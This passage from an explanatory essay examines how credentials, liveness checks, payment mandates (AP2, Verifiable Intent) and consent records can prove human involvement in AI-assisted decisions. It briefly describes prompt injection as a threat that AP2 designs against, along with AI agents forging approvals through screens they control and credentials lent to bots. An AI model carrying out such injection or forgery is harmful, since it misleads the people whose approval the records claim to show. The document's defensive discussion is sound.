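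A common way to do this is to put a secret number s on her device and compute

pseudonym = H(s ‖ name of the website)

where H and ‖ again stand for hashing and joining. A forum gets the same value every time she tries to register, so it can refuse her a second account. A dating site gets a value that looks unrelated. A zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a statement is true without revealing anything else, shows that s belongs to a credential that the issuer signed.

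The result is good evidence that the holder is distinct from the issuer's other enrolled users, but not that she is present now, because she could enrol and later hand her device to an AI agent.

World ID is the best-known scheme of roughly this type. It comes from World (formerly Worldcoin), which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-founded. A person looks into a ball-shaped device called an Orb, which photographs her irises and creates an encrypted record. *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026) reports that Zoom, Bain Capital and VanEck are adopting it. On a Zoom call, a participant can use an app and her phone's camera to check herself against the Orb's record, after which a blue badge appears beside her. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) describes a similar package for banks.

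According to Nusca, the Zoom badge signals that participants are human and that they are who they claim to be. An iris scan alone can't establish who someone is. It can show that the person's eyes haven't been enrolled before, and the camera check adds evidence that the person on camera is the one who enrolled. The person's name must come from another source, such as a passport or an employer's records.

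AgentKit, World's toolkit for AI agents, is for occasions when the human isn't present. ForkLog (2026) dates its launch to 17 March 2026. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* explains that a verified person delegates her World ID to an agent, which can then prove that a unique human backs it without revealing who that is. According to Blockchain News, the person registers her agent, and when it visits a site that supports x402, a payment protocol for agents, the site can request proof of a human backer as well as a payment, or instead of one. Even if she registers a hundred agents, the site can tell that they all belong to the same person and limit them accordingly.

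This is useful for a shop that wants to limit each person to two concert tickets, but it would not help in case 4471. If the agency's AI system had a human backer in this sense, the claimant would learn only that the system belonged to somebody, and she presumably knew that already.

### Objections to enrolling people

The most direct attack on any of these credentials is to borrow or buy one. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if a service lets people use their credentials without limit. People would pass the check and hand their accounts to AI systems, much as bot operators already pay people a fraction of a cent to solve a CAPTCHA. To limit this, Adler and colleagues suggest short expiry dates or regular re-authentication. They also rely on each credential being good for only one account per site, so that a seller has only one account there to sell and the site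 can ban the credential if the buyer misbehaves.

Making credentials scarce works well against someone who needs ten thousand fake accounts, but badly against an office that needs only one. A caseworker who lends her credential to a script can show up to re-authenticate every month and lend it again. Checking her face or iris at every approval would make lending much harder, because she would have to be there each time, but it would also mean collecting more biometric data from her at work.

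Collecting iris data is a serious matter because people can't change their irises the way they can change a stolen password. World says it encrypts its records so the company can't read them, and its chief product officer told Fortune that everything is open source and auditable. These assurances have not always satisfied regulators. Adler and colleagues noted in 2024 that some governments had restricted World's data collection for breaking local law, and that some had since lifted the restrictions. Spain's data protection agency ordered World to stop collecting data in March 2024, and Hong Kong's privacy commissioner did the same that May after finding its collection of face and iris images unnecessary and excessive. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered the deletion of biometric data World had gathered there, partly because the company had offered people cryptocurrency in return for their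 consent.

These orders are evidence about one company's practices, and some predate its current design. They don't count against personhood credentials in general, which don't have to use biometrics. For example, a state could offer a credential to everyone with a tax number.

That alternative doesn't work for people who can't enrol. Adler and colleagues cite a figure of about 850 million people with no official identity document, and refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential. Adler and colleagues reply that a service can reserve credentials for optional extras, that people without one should have other options, and that a new credential might help some of the 3.3 billion people who have no official digital identity for use online. They also suggest that aid organisations and governments could use credentials to screen out fraudulent applications, but concede that extra paperwork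 tends to stop eligible people from claiming.

The concession is important for the claimant in case 4471, who could lose her payment because she failed to prove that she was human. But the objection is much weaker when these tools are used on the caseworker. Proving that a reviewer was present requires only reviewers to enrol, and the agency can give them the equipment and help they need. Some would still have trouble with A-Tag. It needs motion sensors, which desktop computers generally lack, and the liveness software rejects readings taken while the phone is still. A caseworker who can't hold a phone and keeps it on a stand would probably fail the check.

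Relying on a single issuer is also a risk. An issuer could create credentials for people who don't exist, refuse them to people it dislikes, or decide which websites may use them. A hostile government could keep dissidents from enrolling. Adler and colleagues favour several competing issuers, with audits, even though one person could then have five accounts on a website that recognises five issuers. They argue that this is still few enough to frustrate large-scale deception.

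Several issuers would be less of a compromise for the agency, which already knows from its payroll who its caseworker is and doesn't need to know that she is unique in the world. But A-Tag depends on Aerendir's server. Anyone who checks a tag must ask the server whether the key is still valid, and must reject the tag if the server doesn't respond. If Aerendir closed the server before the claimant's appeal, the claimant's lawyer could no longer complete the check under A-Tag's rules, even with A-Tag's public log of keys.

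### Present without looking

Suppose the agency adopts all of these measures. The caseworker signs in with a security key and her fingerprint. She has a World ID. While she is holding her phone, it tags every file she approves, and the staff register connects the phone's key to her name. When case 4471 comes up, she sees the recommendation to refuse and presses "approve" two seconds later without opening the doctor's letter.

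The mechanisms all worked, and the records accurately show that someone touched the device, that she was alive, that she is distinct from everyone else, and that she is the named caseworker. A liveness check with no errors would give the same result, because it measures her hand. Gharib and colleagues state that A-Tag doesn't aim to provide evidence that the user reviewed or understood the file.

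A missing tag can be more useful evidence than a present one. If the agency requires a tag for every refusal and two hundred refusals have none, errors in the liveness check are unlikely to be the explanation. At the Android rate of 0.43%, the check would wrongly reject an honest caseworker about once in two hundred files, and she could try again a second later. The agency would have to explain why nobody seems to have been present for those refusals.

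The agency would also have to show that the caseworker made the tags before the letter went out. A-Tag provides no trusted time, so a tag made the day after the claimant complained would look much like an earlier one. An independent timestamp on each tag would fix that if the agency obtained it before sending the letter.

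## Proof that a person approved a particular action

The caseworker's signed tag for case 4471 shows that she was holding her phone. A record can show that she approved the refusal only if it connects something she did to the refusal.

An approval is a deliberate act by which a person accepts one described action. The description must be specific enough to fit only that action, so "refuse claim 4471" qualifies but "process today's queue" does not.

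Signing in with a passkey or passing a liveness check doesn't prove that the caseworker approved a particular refusal, because neither is tied to a specific claim. Her authority to refuse claims doesn't prove it either, because she has that authority whether or not she uses it.

Gervais (2026), in *What proof of human presence must mean*, draws a similar line for AI agents, arguing that biometric checks must both establish presence and link deliberate approval to specific actions. Burt (2026), in *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity*, reports that the company Token has introduced fingerprint authentication for agents and that another, Proof, is working on signed authorisation. A fingerprint can be an approval if it releases a signature over a description of one payment, but it is only a login if it unlocks an agent for the day.

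### Signing what the screen showed

Banks faced this problem before AI agents did. Since September 2019, EU law has required "dynamic linking" for most electronic payments that people make remotely. The bank must show the payer the amount and the payee, and the code that authenticates the payment must be specific to both. If either changes, the code stops working. A bank can do this roughly as follows:

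code = H(k ‖ amount ‖ payee ‖ n)

Here k is a secret the bank shares with the payer's device, and n is a number they use only once. Suppose a tenant approves a €250 payment to her landlord, and malicious software on her laptop then changes the payee. The bank computes the code for the new payee, gets a different value from the one her device produced, and refuses the payment. A login code that depended only on k and n would have worked for either payee.

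The rule covers the amount and the payee but not what the money buys, so a code for a €900 payment to an electronics shop is valid whether the customer buys one television or two. In case 4471, the outcome and the case number would correspond to the amount and the payee. The agency should add the hash of the refusal letter, so that nobody could substitute different reasons later. EU law also allows one code for a batch of payments if the code is specific to the total and the payees. An office could approve two hundred refusals in the same way, but an accurate receipt would then record a single approval covering all two hundred cases.

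All of this assumes that the payer's screen is accurate. Cryptographers call the requirement "what you see is what you sign", a phrase from a 1998 paper by Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen. The argument for a separate trusted device follows from it:

1. A valid signature establishes which data the key signed.
2. The person agreed to what the screen showed.
3. If one program controls both the screen and the requests to the key, nobody else can tell whether the two were the same.
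4. The screen and the key therefore have to be out of that program's control.

Breckenridge and colleagues pointed out in October 2026 that if an approval travels only through a machine that an AI agent controls, nobody can tell it from a forged one.

Many German banks address this by giving customers a small card reader with its own screen. The reader displays the amount and the payee's account number before it produces a code, and malware on the customer's laptop can't change that display. A fingerprint reader without a screen is much less useful, because it shows that the customer approved something but gives her no independent way to check what it was.

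EU law doesn't require a separate device, which people might refuse to carry. It allows a single phone if the bank keeps the sensitive functions in a separate secure environment. Google added a feature of this kind to Android in 2018, in which protected hardware displays a short message and signs exactly that message. Separation from the agent's software is therefore more important than a second device. A dedicated reader is still easier for outside inspectors to check, because they can examine one model instead of every app on every phone.

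A separate screen also has to be readable. In February 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion after its staff used hardware wallets, small devices that hold signing keys, to approve a transfer. The web page showed a routine transfer, and the wallets' own screens showed the real one in a form that was hard to interpret. A benefits office would have the same difficulty, because a small screen has room for "Refuse claim 4471" and perhaps a reason, but not for the medical file.

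### A purchase by an AI agent

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, applies the idea of dynamic linking to purchases by AI agents. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds of signed document, called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent is buying and goes to the shop. A payment mandate covers how much the agent is paying, to whom and by what method. It goes to the credential provider, such as a digital wallet, and to the companies that process the payment. Either kind is "closed" if it authorises one final purchase and "open" if it only sets limits.

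Suppose a buyer wants the gold sneakers that AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* uses as an example, at $199. If she is there to approve the purchase, it goes through these steps, according to AP2's *Flow Examples*:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs a checkout that lists the sneakers and the total price.
2. The agent drafts both mandates, each of which includes the hash of the shop's signed checkout.
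3. A confirmation screen, which AP2 calls the Trusted Surface, shows the drafts to the buyer and checks who she is, for example with her fingerprint. Once she consents, it signs them.
4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a token for this payment.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the shop. The shop confirms that the mandate matches the current cart, then starts the payment.
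6. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout. The processor and the shop each return a signed receipt.

The payment mandate has to state the payee and the amount, as dynamic linking would require. The hash extends the link to the goods, because a cart with different sneakers would have a different hash. The hash also lets the payment companies confirm they have the right cart without seeing its contents. AP2 requires the shop's signature on the checkout to include some randomness, so that these companies can't work out the contents by hashing likely carts until one matches. In the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which works alongside AP2, the checkout mandate includes the shop's signature, so the buyer's side signs the terms the shop signed.

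If the buyer wants the agent to act while she is away, she approves open mandates in advance. In AP2's sample, these cover one pair of those sneakers, from one shop, for up to $200, within an hour. They also name the agent's public key, so a program with a different key can't use them. Thirteen seconds later, the agent uses its own key to sign a closed payment mandate for $199, then the checkout mandate six seconds after that. The shop and the credential provider each receive the agent's final mandate and the limits relevant to them.

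AP2 lets the buyer limit the shops, the items and quantities, the payment methods, the amount and the date. For repeated purchases, she can also set a frequency and a total budget. These limits are strict. If she allows one pair of shoes, red or blue, and one pair of socks, a cart with red shoes and socks passes, but a cart with both pairs of shoes fails. (The documentation is less strict with itself. It defines a price limit as a whole number of cents, and then gives an example of 100.50.)

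The various parties can check different things:

| Party | What it can check |
|---|---|
| Shop | The mandate matches the checkout that the shop signed, and the items and the shop are within any advance limits |
| Credential provider, and the card network if involved | The payment mandate has a valid signature, and the payee, amount and payment method are within any advance limits |
| Payment processor | The payment token is for this checkout |
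| Investigator in a dispute | Both mandates and both receipts concern the same purchase |

If one of these parties doesn't recognise a limit, it must treat the limit as failed. The shop or the credential provider can then bring the buyer back to approve the final purchase herself.

The mandates are evidence of what the Trusted Surface signed. They show what the user saw only if the Trusted Surface displayed it correctly, so AP2 slightly overstates what they prove about the user when it states that, once an investigator has made all the dispute checks, they can serve as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw". AP2 also leaves open how long anyone has to keep these documents, so some may no longer exist when an investigator needs them.

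### Whose signature it is

AP2 addresses the problem of the inaccurate screen with the Trusted Surface. AP2 is based on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads contains hidden instructions. It therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker and forbids the Trusted Surface from using a language model. A sample request for a $150 rabbit in the documentation lists the text for the confirmation screen separately from the mandates for signing, so the Trusted Surface has to make sure that both describe the same rabbit at the same price.

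A bank's app, a phone's operating system, or ordinary code inside the shopping agent's own app can act as the Trusted Surface. Using code in the agent's app is better than letting the agent draw the confirmation screen, but it offers much weaker protection than the German card reader, because the same company built both the agent and the screen that is supposed to constrain it.

AP2 also allows either the buyer or the company that runs the agent to sign the mandates. In the "User Credential" model, the buyer signs with the key tied to a credential that she received in advance from an issuer the shop trusts. In the "Trusted Agent Provider" model, the company obtains her consent on its own screen and signs with its own key, which the agent must not be able to access.

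The second arrangement is simpler to set up, but the record contains a company's signed statement that the buyer approved, instead of her own signature. The documentation describes AP2's proof of intent as "non-repudiable", meaning that the signer can't deny it later. Here the signer is the company, so the buyer can still deny that she approved anything. For case 4471, the equivalent would be the agency's signed statement that its caseworker approved the refusal. The claimant already has more or less that, without the signature, in the agency's database row.

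### Verifiable Intent and the FIDO Alliance

Mastercard introduced a related framework, Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google, in March 2026. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys, describes AP2 as the layer that defines what a user has authorised and Verifiable Intent as the layer that proves it. These roles overlap somewhat because AP2's mandates are also signed evidence, so it is more useful to compare which people and companies must sign under each framework.

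Legal Context Protocol, a separate project, describes Verifiable Intent as having up to three layers. In the first, an issuer signs a credential that ties the consumer's identity to a means of payment and lasts about a year. In the second, the user signs what she is authorising. The agent signs the third layer, which exists only when the agent acts alone.

Verifiable Intent gives "Buy these 3 tennis balls for $5.99" as an example of a purchase that the user confirms herself. Her signature covers the final values, and the agent only forwards it. For a purchase that the agent makes alone, it gives the example of a racket and some balls for under $300 from a named shop. The user signs only those limits, and the agent chooses the products.

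A bank should get better evidence from this than from an AP2 mandate that the agent's own provider signed, because the provider can't create the user's approval with its own key. The evidence still depends on what the user's screen showed, and it may be old. According to Legal Context Protocol, her authorisation lasts about 15 minutes if she confirms the purchase herself, but between 24 hours and 30 days if the agent acts alone. AP2 recommends the shortest period in which the agent can finish its task.

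The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google* reports that merchants will have enough information about an autonomous purchase to decide whether to ask for further confirmation. This is a sensible safeguard, but the merchant, who makes that decision, profits from the sale. Merchants do have some reason to ask, because the payment could be disputed, and probably more reason for a $2,000 laptop than for tennis balls.

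Both frameworks are still at an early stage. Mastercard said in March that it would build Verifiable Intent into its Agent Pay service in the coming months. Google released version 0.2 of AP2, which added purchases without the human present, when it donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance. In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance announced that a working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa would use both contributions as a starting point for its own specifications. A second group, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, is working on authentication for agents. Neither framework is a standard yet, and the eventual specifications may differ from both.

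### A verified person at the head of the chain

Agents can also pass authority to other agents. Suppose a finance director authorises a purchasing agent to spend up to €10,000 on equipment, and that agent authorises another to spend up to €800 on a laptop. The sequence of credentials from the director to the second agent is a delegation chain. AP2's current version doesn't cover passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another. Even when a chain is technically sound, it usually leads back to a key or an account rather than a person.

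*Verified Human Root Attestation for Agent Delegation Chains and Audit Records* (Zagarella, 2026) proposes putting a verified person at the head of the delegation chain. It is an Internet-Draft dated 24 August 2026 that expires in February 2027. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, but an individual draft is not a standard. Zagarella offers this one as input to a proposed working group on audit records.

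The attestation is a signed statement that an identified person passed a biometric check when the chain began. It has these fields:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Subject | A reference to the person's identity credential, but not the credential itself |
| Liveness | The number and type of biometric checks, the assurance level that the issuer claims, and the time |
| Issuance nonce | A unique identifier for the event at which the person created the delegation |
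| Freshness | How close to that event the liveness check must have been |
| Quorum (optional) | How many people from a group had to take part, with a separately signed statement for each |
| Revocation | Where to check whether the attestation is still valid |
| Issuer and signature | Who vouches for the other fields |

The director signs the original credential, which contains the attestation or a cryptographic commitment to it. Each later credential may narrow the authority but must keep a reference to the attestation, so an agent that removed the reference would invalidate the chain. A shop that receives the second agent's credential can look up the attestation without help from the first agent. If the director revokes the attestation, every credential derived from it becomes invalid.

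Zagarella gives the verifier, here the shop, five duties:

1. Find the attestation to which the chain refers.
2. Check the issuer's signature, and check that the nonce belongs to the event at which this chain began.
3. Check that the liveness check was fresh enough and that enough people took part.
4. Check that nobody has revoked the attestation.
5. Reject the action if the attestation is missing or fails any of these checks.

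The draft doesn't specify how to carry out a biometric check or how good the check has to be, and Zagarella expects outside programmes to certify the issuers. A careless issuer could therefore produce an attestation that passes all five checks. The draft also doesn't set rules for finding out who the person is. An auditor could confirm that an accountable person is at the head of the chain, but would learn her name only if somebody authorised the disclosure.

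A more basic limitation for proof of approval is that none of the attestation's fields describes an action. The credentials contain the limits on what the agent may do, and the attestation only shows that a person was there when somebody issued the original credential. Freshness doesn't help, because Zagarella measures it from the liveness check to the start of the chain, not to the purchase. If the director passes a face check on 1 March and issues the credential two minutes later, the check still counts as fresh when the second agent buys a laptop on 1 August. The shop will accept the attestation unless she has revoked it or the credential has expired.

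The design could come closer to proving approval if each action had its own attestation. The caseworker would pass a biometric check and issue a credential that permitted only the refusal of case 4471. Zagarella allows a person to issue credentials directly, with no further delegation, but warns that the verification then depends entirely on that single event. Two hundred refusals would need two hundred biometric checks, which would be a burden for the office.

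### "Buy it if the price is fair"

Advance approval is most doubtful when the instruction is vague. Suppose a man tells his shopping agent to buy a particular camera "if the price is fair". Shops charge about €650 for it. The agent drafts an open mandate for one camera of that model, from any of three named shops, for up to €600, within a week. The man approves the mandate with his fingerprint. Two days later the manufacturer announces a replacement, and two of the shops cut their price to €450. The agent buys the camera from the third shop for €590, a purchase the man would have refused if the agent had asked him.

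The shop and the credential provider would find nothing wrong, because the model is right, the shop is on his list and the €590 price is below his €600 limit. The mandate shows that the purchase meets the limits he signed. To infer from this that he would have approved it if asked, one would need some reason to think that he would approve every purchase within those limits, and he would not have approved this one.

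The agent turned the word "fair" into a limit of €600, which the man accepted, and the shop never received the original word. AP2 requires the agent to repeat back what it thinks he wants, so the mandate is good evidence that he accepted that figure. One of AP2's examples has the same difficulty. A user asks for two concert tickets "close to the main stage" for no more than $1,000. None of AP2's standard limits can express distance from a stage, so the agent would have to turn the request into a list of acceptable tickets.

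Developers can add new kinds of limit, but each needs an exact procedure for checking it. For example, "fair" could mean no more than 5% above the median price at the three shops. When the agent made its purchase, the prices were €450, €450 and €590, so the median was €450 and a limit of €472.50 would have ruled out the third shop. A shop whose software didn't recognise the new limit would have had to treat it as failed, which would also have stopped the purchase. A better formula helps with prices but can't cover every reason he might have changed his mind, such as losing his job that week or receiving a camera as a present.

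There is still a reasonable case for advance approval. The man made a real decision when he set the limit, perhaps more calmly than he would have at the checkout. Case-by-case approval would also defeat the purpose of using an agent for some purchases, such as the limited-run tickets that Google mentions, which an agent can buy the moment they go on sale. Under AP2, an agent may still choose badly, but the limits are meant to contain the damage. For a camera that he can probably return, this seems acceptable. But the mandate proves only that the agent had authority to buy within certain limits, not that the man approved this purchase.

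EU payment law already makes a similar distinction. A payer can claim a refund within eight weeks if the payment went through the payee, as card payments do, he didn't agree to an exact amount in advance, and the amount was more than he could reasonably have expected. The man with the camera might not benefit, because his bank could argue that he had agreed to anything up to €600.

Fisher and McCormack observe that contract law assumes a human weighed the terms, assessed the other party and decided to commit. They ask how anyone could know afterwards that an agent had applied the limits a human set, and whether the combined effect of many delegated decisions still reflects what the person intended. A signed open mandate is fairly good evidence on the first question, but it doesn't settle the second.

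A benefits agency could use the same arrangement. Each January, the caseworker would pass a biometric check and sign an open mandate for the system to refuse any claim it scored below 40. Every refusal that year would trace back to a live, verified and properly authorised person and fall within the limits she signed. However, she would have approved only the rule, and nobody would have approved the refusal of any particular claim, such as case 4471.

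## Consent layers: proof that a person agreed

The approvals described so far came from buyers, a finance director and a caseworker, but the claimant in case 4471 did not agree to anything. An organisation can also ask the affected person to agree to an AI-assisted decision. A consent layer is meant to let the organisation prove later that the person agreed.

A private employer has more reason than a benefits office to ask for consent to automated decisions. Explicit consent is one of the exceptions that allow solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, but consent given to a public authority is of doubtful validity under EU law, so an agency will usually rely on legislation instead. Suppose a woman applies online for a job as an accounts clerk. To submit the form, she must tick a box beside the sentence "I agree to automated assessment of my application". She ticks it, her phone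 signs the agreement, and that evening an AI system rejects her.

### What makes consent valid

Kancherla, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *Johnny Can't Revoke Consent Either*, list seven requirements for valid consent to online tracking under EU law. The organisation must obtain it before collecting any data and ask in a readable and accessible way, and the consent must be unambiguous. A timestamp and a copy of the form can go a long way towards proving these three. The other four are harder:

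| Condition | What a record can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Freely given | She chose "yes" | Whether she could have chosen "no" without losing out |
| Specific | The purposes listed when she agreed | Whether the organisation kept to them |
| Informed | The text on her screen, if the record includes its hash | Whether she read or understood it |
| Revocable | When she withdrew, if she did | Whether everyone who had her data stopped using it |

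A record is better evidence that consent was "informed" than the table may suggest, because the legal test is mainly whether the organisation gave her the necessary information in clear language. It is weakest as evidence that consent was "freely given". If the form had offered a second button, "No, have a person read my application", and she had still chosen the AI system, her phone would have signed the same sentence. The signature therefore does not show whether she had a real choice.

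Her consent probably isn't valid. The European Data Protection Board's 2020 guidelines on consent call it problematic for employers to rely on the consent of current or future employees, who may fear the consequences of saying no. Kancherla and colleagues make a similar point about websites, where consent may not be freely given if people who withdraw it lose the service and have no alternative. The guidelines also reject the argument that a competitor's offer makes consent free, which would count against the employer if it replied that she could have applied elsewhere.

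The employer would need evidence from outside her record to show that refusal was possible. It could keep the form as it stood that day, so that an inspector could try to submit it with the box unchecked. It could also publish what happened to people who refused. Suppose 5,000 people apply, 400 refuse AI screening, and 40 of those get an interview. If 460 of the other 4,600 also get one, the rate is 10% in both groups, which is fairly good evidence that refusing did little to hurt an applicant's chances. If all 5,000 agree, their signatures are valid, but the absence of refusals strongly suggests that nobody could refuse.

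### From grant to revocation

The Human Channel's *Consent Layer Specification* is self-published and names no company that has built or adopted it, but it is detailed enough to follow through the applicant's case:

1. **Identifier.** She has an identifier, called a SPID, which links the consent record to her.
2. **Purpose and scope.** The record states what the employer may do (assess this application), which data it may use (her CV and test answers) and which AI systems may use them.
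3. **Expiry.** The permission has a start and an end time, perhaps the closing date for the job.
4. **Transmission.** "Smart Packets" carry the permission along with each communication, so a screening company that receives her CV also receives the terms.
5. **Enforcement.** The AI system checks the record before every interaction and halts if the permission has expired or doesn't match.
6. **Revocation.** She withdraws, the record changes from "active" to "revoked", and the next check fails.

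The steps up to transmission are record-keeping. Enforcement depends on whoever runs the AI system, because a program stops only if someone has built it to check the record. A screening company that has already copied a job applicant's CV can skip the check without changing anything in her record. The specification describes the layer as a binding contract between the individual and the AI system, but she can't sue an AI system, so the contract would have to be with the employer or the screening company.

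The specification also has no way to record a refusal. A permission can be pending, active, paused, revoked or expired, and the log includes when people grant and revoke it. If an applicant declined AI screening, her permission would presumably stay "pending" until someone deleted it. The employer would then lose its best evidence that applicants could refuse.

Subhadip Mitra proposes a different design, LLMConsent, in a self-published post on the programmers' site DEV Community. Mitra, in *We Need a Consent Layer for AI*, describes a signed token that contains a hash of the person's data, the models that may use it, an expiry date and a price. One number holds the permissions, with 1 for training a model, 2 for inference (running a trained model on the data), 4 for use by agents and 8 for memory. Since each value is double the one before, every total has only one possible breakdown. The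 sample token has the value 5, which can only be

5 = 1 + 4

so it permits training and use by agents but not inference. The same token sets a price for inference, which suggests how easily a person could misread what she has signed. An applicant who wanted a model to score her CV but not to learn from it would need a 2.

Mitra would store the tokens on a blockchain, so that anyone could check them and the owner could revoke them at any time. To keep the checks fast, he expects companies to run most of them against a local copy. If a company refreshed its copy once a day, a consent withdrawn at nine in the morning might still appear valid until the next day. He acknowledges that enforcement is unsolved. If a company trained a model on a novel without checking for a token, the novelist would still have to sue. His post also asks for volunteers to write the blockchain code, so at that point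 LLMConsent existed only as documents.

### Receipts, and terms that the individual sets

In both designs, the person has to trust records or software that she may have no practical way to inspect. A consent receipt helps by giving her her own copy of the record. The ISO/IEC technical specification *Privacy technologies* (TS 27560, 2023) defines a common structure for consent records and receipts, so that different systems can exchange and update them. The specification was under revision in July 2026.

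A receipt is most useful for proving that consent was specific. If the employer later used the applicant's CV to train a model and claimed that she had agreed, she could produce a receipt that mentions only the assessment of one application. The receipt would be stronger evidence if the employer had signed it, because otherwise the employer could claim that she had edited it. It would not help her prove that she had no choice, since her copy contains the same "yes" as the employer's.

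IEEE 7012, also known as MyTerms, is a standard that has the individual, rather than the company, propose the privacy terms. IEEE, an engineers' association that sets many technical standards, published it in January 2026 (IEEE, 2026). The standard's working group complains in IEEE's *Individual Defined Privacy Terms Roadmap* that companies routinely disregard the choices people make in cookie notices. According to the abstract of a late draft (IEEE, 2025), the individual points to one or more ready-made agreements, and the company accepts one or declines. If it accepts, both sides sign electronically and keep matching records that either can produce in a dispute.

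This could work well for a shopper, because the shop wants her business and may accept her terms to get it. The applicant has much less bargaining power. She could propose terms that let only a person assess her, but the employer could reject them and interview somebody else. The abstract mentions matching records only for agreements that both parties sign, so if the employer refuses, she might have no evidence that she asked for a human.

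The standard is also very new. CPDP's *IEEE 7012/ MyTerms in Practice*, the notice for a May 2026 workshop, lists "potential deployers" among the people its organisers hoped to meet. In the same month, Curtis (2026) proposed rules for hosting, negotiating, signing and auditing the agreements. The proposal, *MyTerms Contract Negotiation Protocol (MCNP)*, is an individual's Internet-Draft that expires on 21 November 2026.

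### The advertising industry's consent string

Most evidence about the large-scale use of consent layers comes from advertising. In April 2018, a month before the GDPR took effect, the trade association IAB Europe published the Transparency and Consent Framework (TCF). *The TCF doesn't really A(A)ID* (2026) describes it as the de facto standard for consent banners in the EU, and it works in phone apps as well as on websites.

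A website that joins the TCF uses a consent management provider, a company that displays the cookie banner, stores the visitor's choice and passes it to advertisers. It stores the choice as a short piece of text called a consent string. One string from November 2018 decodes to four main items:

| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Created | 27 November 2018, 17:24:14 |
| Consent management provider | Number 139 |
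| Purposes allowed | 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 |
| Advertisers allowed | A list of numbers up to 556 |

The version in use at that time had only five purposes, so this visitor had apparently agreed to everything. An advertiser can ask the provider's software for the string or receive it as part of a web address. The advertiser should then check that its number and purpose are on the lists. Unlike The Human Channel's records, a string can also record a refusal, because the list of purposes can be empty.

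In *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?*, Matte, Bielova and Santos (2019) compared stored consent strings with what visitors had chosen. In September 2019 they ran a crawler, a program that visits websites automatically, over 22,949 sites and found 1,426 with TCF banners. The crawler read any string already stored on these sites without interacting with the page. On 560 of them, all in languages the researchers spoke, a person then looked for a way to refuse, refused everything the banner allowed, and read the string again.

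| Suspected violation | Sites tested | Sites affected |
|---|---|---|
| The site stored consent before the visitor chose | 1,426 | 141 (9.9%) |
| The banner offered no way to refuse | 560 | 38 (6.8%) |
| The banner had options ticked in advance | 508 | 236 (46.5%) |
| The site stored full consent after a refusal | 508 | 27 (5.3%) |

The last two tests cover 508 sites because 38 banners gave no way to refuse and 14 were broken or missing. Of the 560 sites, 304 (54%) had at least one suspected violation. Matte and colleagues say "suspected" because only a court can decide whether a site broke the law.

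They also counted cautiously, treating a site as ignoring a refusal only if its string allowed all five purposes, because a company might have argued that some purposes didn't need consent. Another 34 sites stored consent to between one and four purposes after a refusal. Including them would raise the figure from 5.3% to 12%, although some may have had a legal excuse. A second person repeated a selection of the tests without knowing the first result, and where the testers disagreed, the researchers kept the result with fewer violations. The study is old, however, and covers a version of the TCF that IAB Europe has since replaced.

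Matte and colleagues could identify the 27 sites only because they knew what they had clicked. An auditor with only the strings would have seen 27 ordinary records of people who accepted everything. The 38 banners with no way to refuse raise the applicant's problem, because a string may accurately record a click on "OK" without being evidence of a free choice.

Signatures would have fixed part of this. A consent string is encoded but not signed, so any script on a page can write one. On 48 sites, Matte and colleagues found strings sent to advertisers that named a provider other than the site's own, and on 11 of these the ID number didn't match any registered provider. If providers had to sign their strings, advertisers could reject any that no registered provider had signed. But signatures wouldn't have helped on the 27 sites, where the wrong answer came from the software that was supposed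 to record the visitor's choice.

Some providers kept the consent string in a cookie that every other provider could read, so that a visitor's answer on one site would count on others. On 20 sites, this shared cookie contained consent after the researchers had refused, so the false record could spread to other sites.

The average site made 39.6 requests to tracking companies after the researchers accepted and 28.8 after they refused, a reduction of 27%. But it made only 22.5 before they touched the banner. Matte and colleagues suspect that some advertising scripts wait for an answer of any kind before they load.

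### Withdrawing consent

EU law gives people the right to withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing. Once someone withdraws, the organisation must stop using the data and delete them unless it has another legal ground for keeping them. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier processing unlawful. If the applicant withdrew consent after her rejection, the employer would have to stop scoring her, but the rejection would stand.

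Between March and June 2024, Kancherla and colleagues tested consent withdrawal on the 158 of the 200 most popular websites that they could reach. On 32 of these, people who had agreed through the banner had to withdraw somewhere else or by other means. On 33, people needed at least two steps to find the withdrawal option, although the banner had appeared automatically. Of the 120 sites where the researchers could test the effect of withdrawal, 69 (57.5%) kept advertising or analytics cookies that required consent.

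The researchers also examined the consent records themselves on a larger group of sites with consent management providers. Of 136 sites with a TCF string, a common type of consent record, 22 still stored consent after the person had withdrawn it. On 101 sites, companies that had been told of the consent were never told of its withdrawal. Just over half of the 251 sites in this group that offered withdrawal had neither of these problems nor a similar fault in another common type of record.

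The 101 sites show a weakness in any system that sends copies of a permission along with the data. A copy doesn't change when the original does, so somebody has to tell everyone who has one. According to Kancherla and colleagues, data protection authorities have set no specific requirements for this. In *Are cookie banners indeed compliant with the law?* (2020), Santos, Bielova and Matte argued that the website should delete the stored consent and inform every third party that had received it.

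Alternatively, each recipient can look up the current permission before using the data. The Human Channel's specification calls for both methods, with a copy in each Smart Packet and a check of the central record before every interaction. Its log also lists the AI systems that have permission, so the employer would at least know whom to notify. With these checks, however, whoever keeps the central record learns when each company uses the applicant's data, and if the record goes offline, companies must either stop work or carry on without checking.

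### The rulings on the TCF

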